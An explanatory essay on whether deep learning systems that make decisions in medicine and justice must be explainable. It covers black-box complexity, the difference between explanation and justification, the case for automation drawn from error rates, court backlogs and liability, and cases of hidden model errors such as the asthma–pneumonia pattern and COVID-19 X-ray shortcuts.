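# Explainability and automation of high-stakes decisions by deep learning in medicine and justice

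## What a deep learning decision is and what it means to explain one

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Millions or billions of learned numbers determine how such a network behaves, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 hospitals used deep networks to help diagnose disease and police forces used them to recover evidence from video. Judges were consulting proprietary risk scores on bail and sentencing by 2017, according to *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), though such scores don't necessarily come from deep networks.

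A wrong decision in medicine or justice can take away a person's life, health, liberty or livelihood. People often demand that somebody be able to explain a deep learning system before anyone lets it make such decisions. What this demand requires depends on how a network gets from input to output, and on which of several things people mean by "explain".

Suppose a woman of 70 comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. One intensive-care bed is free, and several patients could use it. From her record, a neural network estimates her chance of benefiting from the bed at 0.4. The hospital offers beds only at 0.5 or above, so she does not get one. Researchers already build machine-learning triage models for intensive care because emergency rooms are overcrowded and late admission to intensive care raises mortality, according to *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning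 models for triage patients*. *Prediction of sudden cardiac death using artificial intelligence* discusses a similar choice that cardiologists face when a model's risk estimate counts against giving a patient an implanted defibrillator that might save their life.

### From a case file to an output

A network works only on numbers, so a scan must first become a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel, and a case file a list of measurements, codes and numerically encoded words. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and commonly passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on until the last layer produces the score.

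Now shrink the hospital's network to one unit and two inputs. Let $a$ be the patient's age in decades above 50, and let $l$ be blood lactate, a marker of tissues short of oxygen, in units above normal. Suppose that training ended with

$$h = \max(0,\; a + l - 3), \qquad \text{score} = 0.6 - 0.2h.$$

The woman has $a = 2$ and $l = 2$, so $h = 1$ and her score is 0.4. A man of 50 with the same lactate has $a = 0$, so $h = 0$, his score is 0.6, and he gets a bed. Raising both patients' lactate by one unit lowers her score to 0.2 but leaves his at 0.6. The weight on lactate is 1 in both cases, so the weight alone doesn't show that lactate counts against her but not against him. Seeing this requires running the whole calculation, which takes a few seconds for a network with one unit. A real network has a vast number of weights, and most of its units take in the outputs of other, unnamed units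 rather than quantities like age or lactate.

Nobody picked the 3 or the 0.2 either. Developers collect the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, start the weights at random values, and have a program compare each output with what really happened. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes through the collection many times. The only general explanation for a weight's value is that it helped to reduce the error on past cases. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that any further reason for the importance of a feature has to come from the people who made the choices during training.

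Anyone with the network's file can look up each weight and, given enough years, repeat the calculation by hand. But we lack a level of description between the single weight and the final score, like the one that lets a cardiologist talk about a leaking valve without following every cell in it. Each layer of a deep network turns its input into more abstract representations that spread over many units, and there may be no unit that stands for "frail" or "septic". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes that medicine also relies on incomplete theories, but argues that networks differ because it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, the interaction of layers, the way training searched for weights, or the data. Mathematical work in statistics and optimisation addresses why networks can learn at all, but does not explain why the woman's score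 was 0.4.

### Complexity and secrecy

*Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* defines a black box as a system whose internal elements are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for humans to interpret. The hospital may have bought its system from a company that treats the workings as a trade secret. The woman's doctor and lawyer then cannot examine it, even if it is a five-item points score that anyone could add up. Or the hospital could own the network, with every weight on its own servers, and still have no idea why the score was 0.4.

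Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court order, a statute or a tougher purchasing contract can end secrecy, but none of them addresses complexity. Publishing all the weights would not help the woman understand the decision. It therefore helps to check which problem someone is complaining about. A defendant who objects that he cannot see the formula behind his risk score is objecting to secrecy, and his objection would be just as strong if the formula were a simple sum.

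### Explaining one decision and explaining the network

Ras and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as any information that helps a user understand, and tell others, why a model shows a certain pattern of decisions and how individual decisions come about. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model as a whole. A local explanation might tell the woman that her age and lactate together pulled her score below 0.5, and that she would have scored 0.6 if her lactate had been one unit lower. A global explanation would state that lactate has no effect on the score until age and lactate together pass a certain point, after which it has a large effect. The woman's local explanation is accurate for her but doesn't help the man of 50, whose lactate had no effect on his score.

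The kind of explanation needed also depends on who is asking. In McDermid and colleagues' scheme, a regulator wants a global explanation before approving the network. The doctor wants a local one in time to act on it. The woman's family want a local one afterwards if they mean to challenge the refusal.

An explanation can also come either from the model itself or from a separate method. The two-line network above is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its actual calculation, so the model serves as its own explanation. A hospital that keeps its large network needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, often by fitting a second, simpler model to the behaviour of the first. Such an explanation can lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation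 Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists ten publications, from 2018 to 2025, that argue against these methods in high-stakes settings. Using interpretable models everywhere would avoid this risk, but it is disputed how far they can replace deep networks on scans and free text.

A faithful explanation, one that accurately describes a model's behaviour, can still be useless to the people it is for (*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026). For example, a printout of every weight and every intermediate sum would be perfectly faithful but of no use to them.

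### Explanation and justification

Even a flawless explanation of the 0.4 would not show that the refusal was right. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, retell the case of a system that learned to predict the risk of death from pneumonia. Its model gave patients with asthma and heart problems a much lower risk than healthy people. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had kept those patients under strict supervision and the extra care had kept them alive. If the bed network had learned the same pattern and the woman had asthma, it would predict a low risk for her and therefore little benefit from a bed. A faithful explanation would be that her asthma counted against her, which would fully explain the refusal and also show that it was a mistake.

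Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use terms from the philosophy of action to distinguish explanation from justification. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is one that makes the act right or permissible. Their example is a man who gives blood because he wants a free test for a disease he may be carrying. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anybody at risk. An explanation of a network aims to give something like a motivating reason, while a justification needs a normative one. They think that a justification for a patient's low place in a queue for kidneys would appeal to need, the likely success of the transplant and expected survival, and perhaps to a rule that race and religion must never be considered.

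A decision can also be justified without being explained. If the woman would probably recover on an ordinary ward and the next patient would die there, giving him the bed may be right even though nobody can trace how the network arrived at either score. Part of what needs justifying also lies outside the network. Someone chose 0.5 as the cut-off and decided that beds should go by expected benefit rather than order of arrival. We can't judge those choices by explaining the network.

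A request for justification can also mean two things: whether the hospital is justified in using the network at all, or whether it was justified in turning this woman away. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the two questions require different evidence. Reliability depends on the model's overall track record, which experts establish and the public has a right to be assured of. Contesting a decision requires information about that decision, in a form that a layperson can use. A network with an excellent record will still be wrong about some patients, and the woman cannot find out from the record alone whether she is one of them.

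### Three degrees of automation

McDermid and colleagues speak of systems that assist the human decision-maker and systems that replace one. There is a stage in between that deserves its own place, which gives three degrees:

- Advice. The 0.4 appears on the doctor's screen along with the blood results and the notes, and the doctor decides. The usual name for this is decision support.
- Action after approval. The system drafts the refusal, and it takes effect once a doctor signs it.
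- Autonomous decision. The refusal takes effect without anybody reviewing the woman's case.

A system that requires human approval can become autonomous in practice without any change to the software. For example, a doctor who has sixty drafts to sign before the end of a shift reviews little of what they sign. An autonomous decision is still autonomous if people can appeal it afterwards. Babic and colleagues suggest that for some middling decisions people might apply for a justification after the fact, much as they might appeal to a higher court. That could work for a loan, but it may come too late for a patient who needs an intensive-care bed.

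Most AI in intensive care is at the level of advice or has not reached it yet. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* concentrates on predictive models and decision support that hospitals are using or still evaluating, and *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that only 5% of published models reach a prospective study. Explanation matters even when a tool only advises. The same paper reports that a main concern of clinicians is being able to partly trace a tool's reasoning, because they want to keep their share of responsibility for the final decision. At the autonomous level, no doctor is there to give reasons of their own, so any explanation the woman receives has to come from the system or the people who run it.

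### The central argument

The argument for explainability, in its usual form, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep networks match or beat professionals on a growing number of tests of medical and legal judgement.
2. That success creates pressure to let them make decisions and not merely advise.
3. A decision about someone's life or liberty calls for reasons that the person can understand.
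4. Deep networks do not readily supply such reasons.
5. So deep networks must be explainable before they make decisions of this kind.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are claims of fact. Premise 3 is a moral and legal claim, and its weakness is that "reasons" can mean either an explanation or a justification. If the hospital owes the woman an explanation of how the network reached 0.4, premise 4 is a serious obstacle and the conclusion follows fairly directly. If it owes her a justification, it might be able to give one by citing trial results and a published rule for allocating beds, even though the network is still opaque.

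The argument took shape around 2017, when Samek and colleagues made nearly all of it. They wrote that AI systems were matching or surpassing human performance on more and more complex tasks, that their nested non-linear structure made them black boxes, and that trusting one by default in medical diagnosis would be "irresponsible". They saw that the stakes matter, since the lack of an explanation did no harm when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that no expert understood. They also wanted a human expert to be able to validate every far-reaching decision. This demand goes beyond explanation, but later writers often conflate the two.

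In October 2017, Campolo and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute at New York University, recommended that public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems because of the threat to due process. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* (2017) treated the recommendation as largely about deep learning. But it also covers unvalidated models and systems licensed from outside vendors, and its minimum requirement is public auditing, testing and review, so secrecy and lack of testing worried the institute at least as much as complexity did.

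Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, called deep learning's lack of explanations a major drawback in precision medicine and law enforcement. The same year, a House of Lords committee found it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this made the system less powerful and accurate, according to a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*. Ras and colleagues asked how a professional who is accountable for a decision can trust a network's recommendation and justify acting on it.

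*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) still makes the argument for law, and *Transparent AI* (2025) makes it for medicine. The latter compares a hypothetical diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time and gives no explanations with a physician who errs 15% of the time and can explain every decision. It claims that most stakeholders would hesitate to trust the tool, but gives no survey evidence. The invented error rates also support using the tool, since among a thousand patients the physician would make 150 mistakes and the tool would make 20. Someone who prefers the physician has to say what value the explanations have for the 130 additional patients who would be misdiagnosed.

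Four positions have formed around the argument, and they part at different premises.

- Automate where machines decide better. Its holders accept premises 1 and 2, and treat the pressure to automate as a good moral reason, since the worse decision-maker costs lives. They deny premise 3 wherever giving reasons would mean accepting more errors.
- Require explanations. Its holders accept all four premises and the conclusion.
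- Rely on tested accuracy. Its holders accept premise 4 but deny that premise 3, properly understood, requires an explanation of the network. Babic and colleagues belong here with a condition attached: people can trust a model that nobody can explain, provided that it is reliable and its use is justifiable.
- Keep the decision with an accountable person. Its holders accept premises 3 and 4 and resist the pressure in premise 2. They find the conclusion too weak, because even a fully explained network cannot answer to the woman for the refusal or bear the consequences if it was wrong.

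## The case for automating decisions about health and liberty

Suppose a country's hospitals or courts make 100,000 decisions of one kind each year, and the professionals who make them are wrong 10% of the time. They make 10,000 mistakes a year, while a machine that is wrong 8% of the time would make 8,000. If the country still leaves these decisions to the professionals, 2,000 more people a year get the wrong treatment, go without the right one, or are jailed when they should be free.

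Anyone who keeps professionals in charge has to justify the 2,000 additional errors to the people who suffer them. The machine only has to be better than the people who decide now. The argument for automation also doesn't trade one person's loss against another's gain, because nobody knows beforehand whose case will go wrong. Everyone facing a decision runs a 10% risk of error with the professional and an 8% risk with the machine. They all seem to have a selfish reason to choose the machine, and an explanation would have to be worth a good deal to them to outweigh it. The harm of keeping professionals in charge is also easy to overlook, because a patient whom a doctor misdiagnoses rarely learns that a machine would have got it right.

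The 8% is a made-up figure. Real figures for a particular task can come only from medical trials and studies of bail and judging, but defenders of automation also have general reasons to expect machines to do better than people.

### Formulas against experts

The oldest of these grounds dates from 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure such as an equation. It reports that across 136 studies the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical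 one.

The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts did better in only about one study in twenty, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Most of the remaining studies were close to ties, in which case the formula is still preferable if it costs less, as it usually does.

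The advantage of statistical methods may be smaller in some fields. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. It found 67 studies from 56 years of research and reported "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

These studies compare only ways of combining information that somebody has already collected. A doctor may be excellent at noticing that a patient is confused but poor at weighing confusion against age and blood pressure, and a formula that does the weighing still needs someone to notice the confusion. The evidence also comes from tests of equations and other formal procedures done before deep networks were in use. A hospital could reasonably read it as a reason to adopt an interpretable model, such as a points score that fits on a card. Using Meehl's work to defend a black box requires the further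 claim that the deep network outperforms the points score.

### Different answers to the same case

Two professionals who read the same file often reach different conclusions. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" and distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. A court whose judges are too harsh on average is biased, but a court can also be noisy, with some judges too harsh and others too lenient, even if its average sentence is right.

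Noise sets a floor under the error rate. Take a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and let $d$ be the share of cases on which two professionals disagree. In each of those cases exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ must satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

If two doctors disagree about 20 of every 100 scans, their average error rate is at least 10%, and it is higher if they also share some mistakes. A hospital can measure how often they disagree without knowing the right answers, by giving both doctors the same scans.

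A network with fixed weights always produces the same output for the same input, unless its developers add randomness, as they commonly do with chatbots. Its consistency removes this floor, but errors may remain. A system that refused bail to everybody would have no noise, but it could still detain people who should be released. In justice, consistency is also valuable in itself, because even people who disagree about the right sentence for a burglary can agree that it shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case.

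### Shortage and delay

Often the alternative to a machine's decision is a long wait for a professional's, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. India's law minister told the upper house of parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases were pending in the country's courts, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026) (a crore is ten million). A year earlier, figures from India's Ministry of Law and Justice (2025) added up to 53.1 million. District and subordinate courts held 49.8 million of the 2026 total. Of these, 5.4 million had been pending for more than ten years and 81,275 for more than thirty, according to The Indian Express' *11.73 lakh court cases pending for over 20 years in India* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000).

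The numbers for England and Wales are much smaller, but the courts there still have large backlogs. The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). It completed 27,837 cases in the three months to that date, and at that rate it would need almost nine months to clear the backlog even if no new cases arrived. Magistrates' courts, which handle the rest, had 380,230 open cases on the same day, 70% more than at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026).

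The Crown Court backlog fell slightly at the start of the year, according to the Bar Council's *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials* (2026), but the cases in it are getting older. The median age of an open case rose by 14% during 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026) reports that 21,002 cases had been open for a year or more by the end of 2025.

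Delay strengthens the case for automation. A defendant acquitted after a year in custody has still lost that year, so a machine that decides slightly worse than a judge could do less harm than a long wait for the judge. Joymalya Bagchi, a judge of India's Supreme Court, made a limited version of this argument in November 2026. Singh (2026), in the Hindi report *अदालतों में 5 करोड़ से ज्यादा मामले लंबित*, quotes him as saying that courts should consider settling routine, calculable cases through AI so that judges can spend their time on complex ones. He also insisted that human judgement must remain the basis of justice. His example of an algorithm was the multiplier that Indian courts use to calculate compensation after road accidents, which is far simpler than a deep network.

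Appointing more judges is an alternative to automation. In *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, Mohanty (2026) quotes a retired High Court judge, S. R. Singh, who blames the backlog on slow appointments. He says officials know retirement dates years ahead but start looking for a successor only after the judge has gone. The number of vacancies is unclear, because the article's text gives more than 7,300 in the district judiciary and its sub-heading gives more than 2,000. Faster decisions also wouldn't fix delays that arise before a trial starts. In the spring of 2026, a quarter of Crown Court trials were "ineffective", the Ministry's term for trials that do not go ahead on the day and need a new date.

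### Bias that somebody can measure

Defenders also claim that an algorithm's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's. A researcher can't find out whether a judge treats black defendants more harshly by having the judge decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed, because the judge would notice. With access to a network, a researcher can run ten thousand files through it, change only the defendant's race in each, run them again and count how many outputs change. If too many do, the developers can adjust the network and repeat the test the same afternoon. Retraining a few hundred judges takes longer, and its effect is hard to measure.

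Elie Mystal, a legal commentator, thinks none of this will happen. In *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) argues that AI judges will be as biased as human judges because they can only reproduce the racism in the legal system they learn from. He adds that private companies will own the systems, so defendants won't be able to examine them and the companies will be able to alter them in secret.

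The second complaint, about secrecy, seriously weakens the defenders' claim, which holds only for people who are allowed to run the test. A government could fix that by refusing to buy any system that outsiders can't test. The first complaint is harder to answer. Suppose police arrest people in one district more often for the same conduct. A network that learns from arrest records will rate that district's residents as riskier, and changing the entry for race will not reveal this if the address carries the same information. Comparing the predictions with later arrests won't reveal it either, because those arrests are skewed in the same way. The claim is therefore much more convincing for bias in how a system treats its inputs than for bias in the records that developers treat as the truth.

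### How capability becomes pressure

Three things make it unlikely that a better machine would go unused. The first two are cost and backlogs. Mystal quotes Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, who expects AI to "drive costs way down" for people who currently go without legal help. In England, the court backlog has already led the government to propose speeding up cases without automation, by restricting jury trials and moving cases from the Crown Court to the magistrates' courts. The Bar Council objects that magistrates' courts have a record backlog of their own.

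The third is liability, and here the main argument comes from Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of care, roughly what the law expects of a competent practitioner. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At some point a machine becomes demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a certain condition.
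2. A hospital that still relies on doctors alone misses a case that the machine would probably have caught, and the patient sues.
3. The court finds that competent care now includes the machine, so both the hospital and the doctor were negligent.
4. Other hospitals and their insurers take note and adopt it.
5. A doctor who has the machine and disagrees with it now faces a "terrible malpractice risk". If she overrides it and is wrong, its output is evidence against her.

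By the fifth step, the doctor has a strong incentive to approve whatever the machine produces, and the hospital has less and less reason to pay her. Froomkin and colleagues expect economic pressure to have the same effect even without lawsuits. Falling salaries in radiology might protect jobs for a while, but the authors think demand for radiologists "could shrink to near zero" in the longer run, while students who care about pay choose other specialties.

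They offer this as a warning. They want the legal standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor, and they admit that this will be expensive, since hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. They also limit the argument to places where lawsuits provide much of the regulation. A country with a centralised national health system might manage the change administratively.

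The third step is the most open to dispute. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that statistical superiority alone does not oblige doctors to adopt or rely on an AI system. Berz says they have that duty only where institutions have endorsed the system and it is transparent enough for doctors to make an informed judgement about the individual patient. If courts agree, an accurate black box could stay optional indefinitely, and the liability pressure would fall mainly on hospitals that ignore systems their doctors can understand. In any case, the liability argument covers only medicine. Judges in common-law countries are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the pressure on courts to automate comes from case backlogs and budgets.

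### Who bears the remaining errors

The reduction of 2,000 mistakes is a net figure, because the machine's 8,000 mistakes need not be a subset of the professionals' 10,000. If the two share 5,000 mistakes, for example, automation spares 5,000 people from a mistake and harms 3,000 whom a professional would have treated correctly.

If those 3,000 are scattered unpredictably through the population, the defenders have a good answer, because each of them still faced a lower risk beforehand. It is a different matter if they have something in common. Say that 90,000 of the people belong to a majority and 10,000 to a minority, and the professionals are wrong about 10% of each. The machine is wrong about 7% of the majority and 17% of the minority:

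| | Professionals' errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90,000) | 9,000 | 6,300 |
| Minority (10,000) | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The average has improved just as before, but members of the minority now have a selfish reason to refuse the machine. A defender can reply that the country should use the machine for the majority and keep professionals for everyone else, which would bring the total down to 7,300, lower than with either alone. The arithmetic is sound, but the plan requires somebody to have measured the error rate for the right group, and people can belong to a badly served group that nobody has thought to count, such as patients with two rare conditions at once. It would also mean sorting patients or defendants by group, which may be unlawful where the group is a race.

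### One error at every site

Second opinions help because doctors make different mistakes. If two doctors each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in 1%. The true figure is well above 1%, because real doctors learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard. A network that misses the disease in 8% of these patients will still miss it in 8% if they go to another hospital that runs the same network, because two copies given the same input produce the same answer.

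Froomkin and colleagues call the wider danger a "diagnostic monoculture", in which a whole specialty standardises on one mechanised approach. They worry most that nobody would notice a mistake. Suppose a network consistently mistakes disease A for disease B. Doctors treat the patients for B, some recover anyway, and the hospital records them as cases of B. The next version of the network learns from these records. Nobody has tried the treatment for A on such patients, so no data suggest that it would have worked better. If a second system chooses the treatments, they become more uniform too, and the error is even harder to see. There are also fewer specialists left who might have suspected it.

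A comment on the article on Equitable Growth's site doubts that this can happen with diagnosis. Diagnoses assign patients to categories that humans have specified, and doctors later judge whether a diagnosis was correct, so doctors are still needed. On this view, the problem arises only when a system recommends treatments because similar patients did better on them and cannot explain why. This seems right for a tumour, where a biopsy can confirm or rule out the diagnosis regardless of the network's output. It's less reassuring for conditions that doctors confirm mainly by watching how the patient responds to treatment. Courts have a similar problem, because a defendant held because of a system's decision cannot show that release would have been safe.

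Defenders also reply that an error shared by many hospitals can be corrected in all of them within days by updating the network. When one doctor learns from a mistake, the lesson may never reach another hospital. Fast correction is an advantage once somebody has found the error. To make that more likely, Froomkin and colleagues consider keeping a control group, setting a "red team" against a "blue team", and running alternative AI systems alongside each other. All of these cost money, and cost was one of the reasons for automating.

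### Whether the test measures the whole decision

An error rate measures performance on the task that researchers chose to test. Froomkin and colleagues mention a Google network that classified skin cancers as well as experienced dermatologists did. They also cite the machine-learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who object that the network achieved its low error rate on a fixed set of test data, whereas dermatologists have to cope with widely varying circumstances and unpredictable changes. The comparison therefore covered only the part of a dermatologist's job that the network also did.

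Some of what gets left out is a matter of preferences or values rather than prediction. The network that gave the woman with pneumonia a score of 0.4 estimated her chance of benefiting from an intensive-care bed. If she had told a nurse that she did not want intensive care, even a perfect estimate would be the wrong basis for a decision. A bail system may predict accurately who will miss a court date, but the judge also has to decide how much risk justifies taking away somebody's job and freedom.

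Defenders can answer that prejudice and noise also affect the unmeasured part of a decision, and that a professional who claims to be weighing something no test can measure may just be guessing. They can also propose automating the prediction and having a legislature or hospital board settle the values in advance, by fixing a cut-off in a published rule. This works for reading a scan, where the prediction is nearly the whole task, but much less well for sentencing, where people disagree about what a correct answer would be, and so about what the 8% would be a percentage of.

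## The case for requiring an explanation

A hospital that refuses a bed to the woman with pneumonia might owe an explanation to several people, and they would use it for different things. Writers who want to require explanations give five main reasons:

- Errors. Developers, doctors and regulators need to find mistakes that test scores hide, preferably before a system decides anything.
- Contest. The patient or defendant needs to know how to challenge the outcome, or how to get a better one next time.
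- Grounds. The doctor or judge who acts on an output needs a reason to believe it in this case.
- Respect. People who live under an institution's power have a claim to know the rules by which it treats them.
- Discrimination. Affected groups, regulators and courts need to know whether a system treats people worse because of race, sex or disability.

Some of these reasons require an account of what happened inside the model, while others require only a justification or a fair appeal.

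### Errors that a test score hides

The asthma and pneumonia case that Samek and colleagues retold comes from a mid-1990s research project. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a network scored 0.86 on a standard measure, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted facts about the patient, scored 0.77. On a second set, the gap was only about 0.02.

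The project also tried a method that was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to the abstract of Caruana's 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real, since patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care.

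A test score could not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, that 20% would die at home, and that 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for the asthma patients will do very well on the test, but its prediction holds only if they continue to receive intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because their risk looks lower than other patients', 20% of them will die.

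The researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew several ways to fix, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they didn't know of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which a researcher could change to zero or to a positive number.

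Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which held the records of 14,199 patients, and fitted an interpretable model:

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and each $f_j$ is a graph of how much one fact about the patient, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk score $s$. Each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map that does the same for a selected pair of facts. The model had 56 of these terms. The asthma graph showed at a glance that asthma lowered the score, and an expert could delete or redraw the graph. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the score, which the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not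 confirmed it.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair only if someone is going to use it to choose patients' care. Even a perfectly clear graph therefore needs a reader who knows how hospitals treat asthma and what the model is supposed to decide.

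The pneumonia case is strong evidence that a model can score well on tests and still make a lethal mistake. It is weaker evidence that people need to see inside a neural network, because the researchers found the pattern in a readable model trained on the same records and only inferred that the networks had learned it too.

Image models are harder to check, because a pixel has no name like "asthma" that a doctor could question. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* used interpretability methods to find which parts of a chest X-ray affected the output of networks that detect COVID-19. One was the laterality marker, a label that shows which side of the patient is which. When the researchers swapped the markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, the marker type more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds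 of the disease, and the other type lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The markers differed consistently between the datasets, so a network could score better by recognising where an image came from, which would be useless at a hospital with other markers.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, and removing the obvious cues does not always stop it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks that told COVID-19 from other pneumonia partly by signs specific to the source of the data, even after researchers cropped the X-rays to the lungs and removed several other known cues. The researchers could only guess what the signs were, but one may have been the signature of a machine in a COVID-19 ward. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open problem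 and cites networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors have already inserted to treat it. Newer systems that handle both text and images have the same weakness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one such model used pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads to call an X-ray abnormal, although these show only that a doctor already suspected illness.

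Of the reasons for requiring an explanation, finding hidden errors most clearly requires knowing what causes the model's output internally, or at least which features drive it. The people who build, approve and buy the system need this knowledge, and they need a global explanation. But in the COVID-19 study, the explanation only raised a suspicion. Swapping the markers proved it, and that test requires only inputs and outputs. Tests at other hospitals can also show that a network fails, though they may not show why. A clinical trial might have exposed the asthma fault, but some patients in the trial could have died because of it.

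### Contesting a decision or changing the next one

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known case of people who could not contest a state's decisions about them. It did not involve deep learning. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or as owing large debts. It demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros in total, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. A statistical risk model helped select claims for checking, and officials handled the selected claims. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, or received files with much of the text blacked out. For years the courts upheld the demands for full repayment. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice,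 and the government resigned the following month.

The parents would have learned from a complete account of the risk model why an official opened their file, but not why they owed the money. They needed the accusation, the evidence and the rule that turned a missing signature into a debt of thousands of euros to understand that. They also needed a court willing to ask whether the rule was proportionate. Most of this is justification and appeal, and the state could have provided it without explaining any algorithm.

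*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives a similar example from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to detect people who had received too much in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the benefits they had claimed. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed support. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without any details about why the system had produced theirs.

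This worked because the method was a single division, which anybody can understand and object to. A deep network may have no such rule to publish. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) distinguishes several things a person might dispute. Someone who thinks the data are wrong or incomplete only needs to know which data the system used, but someone who accepts every fact and objects to the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was. One proposal would let people suggest an alternative decision rule and test it against the system's own. Buijsman doubts that this would work for an opaque network, because nobody knows exactly where its boundary between yes and no lies.

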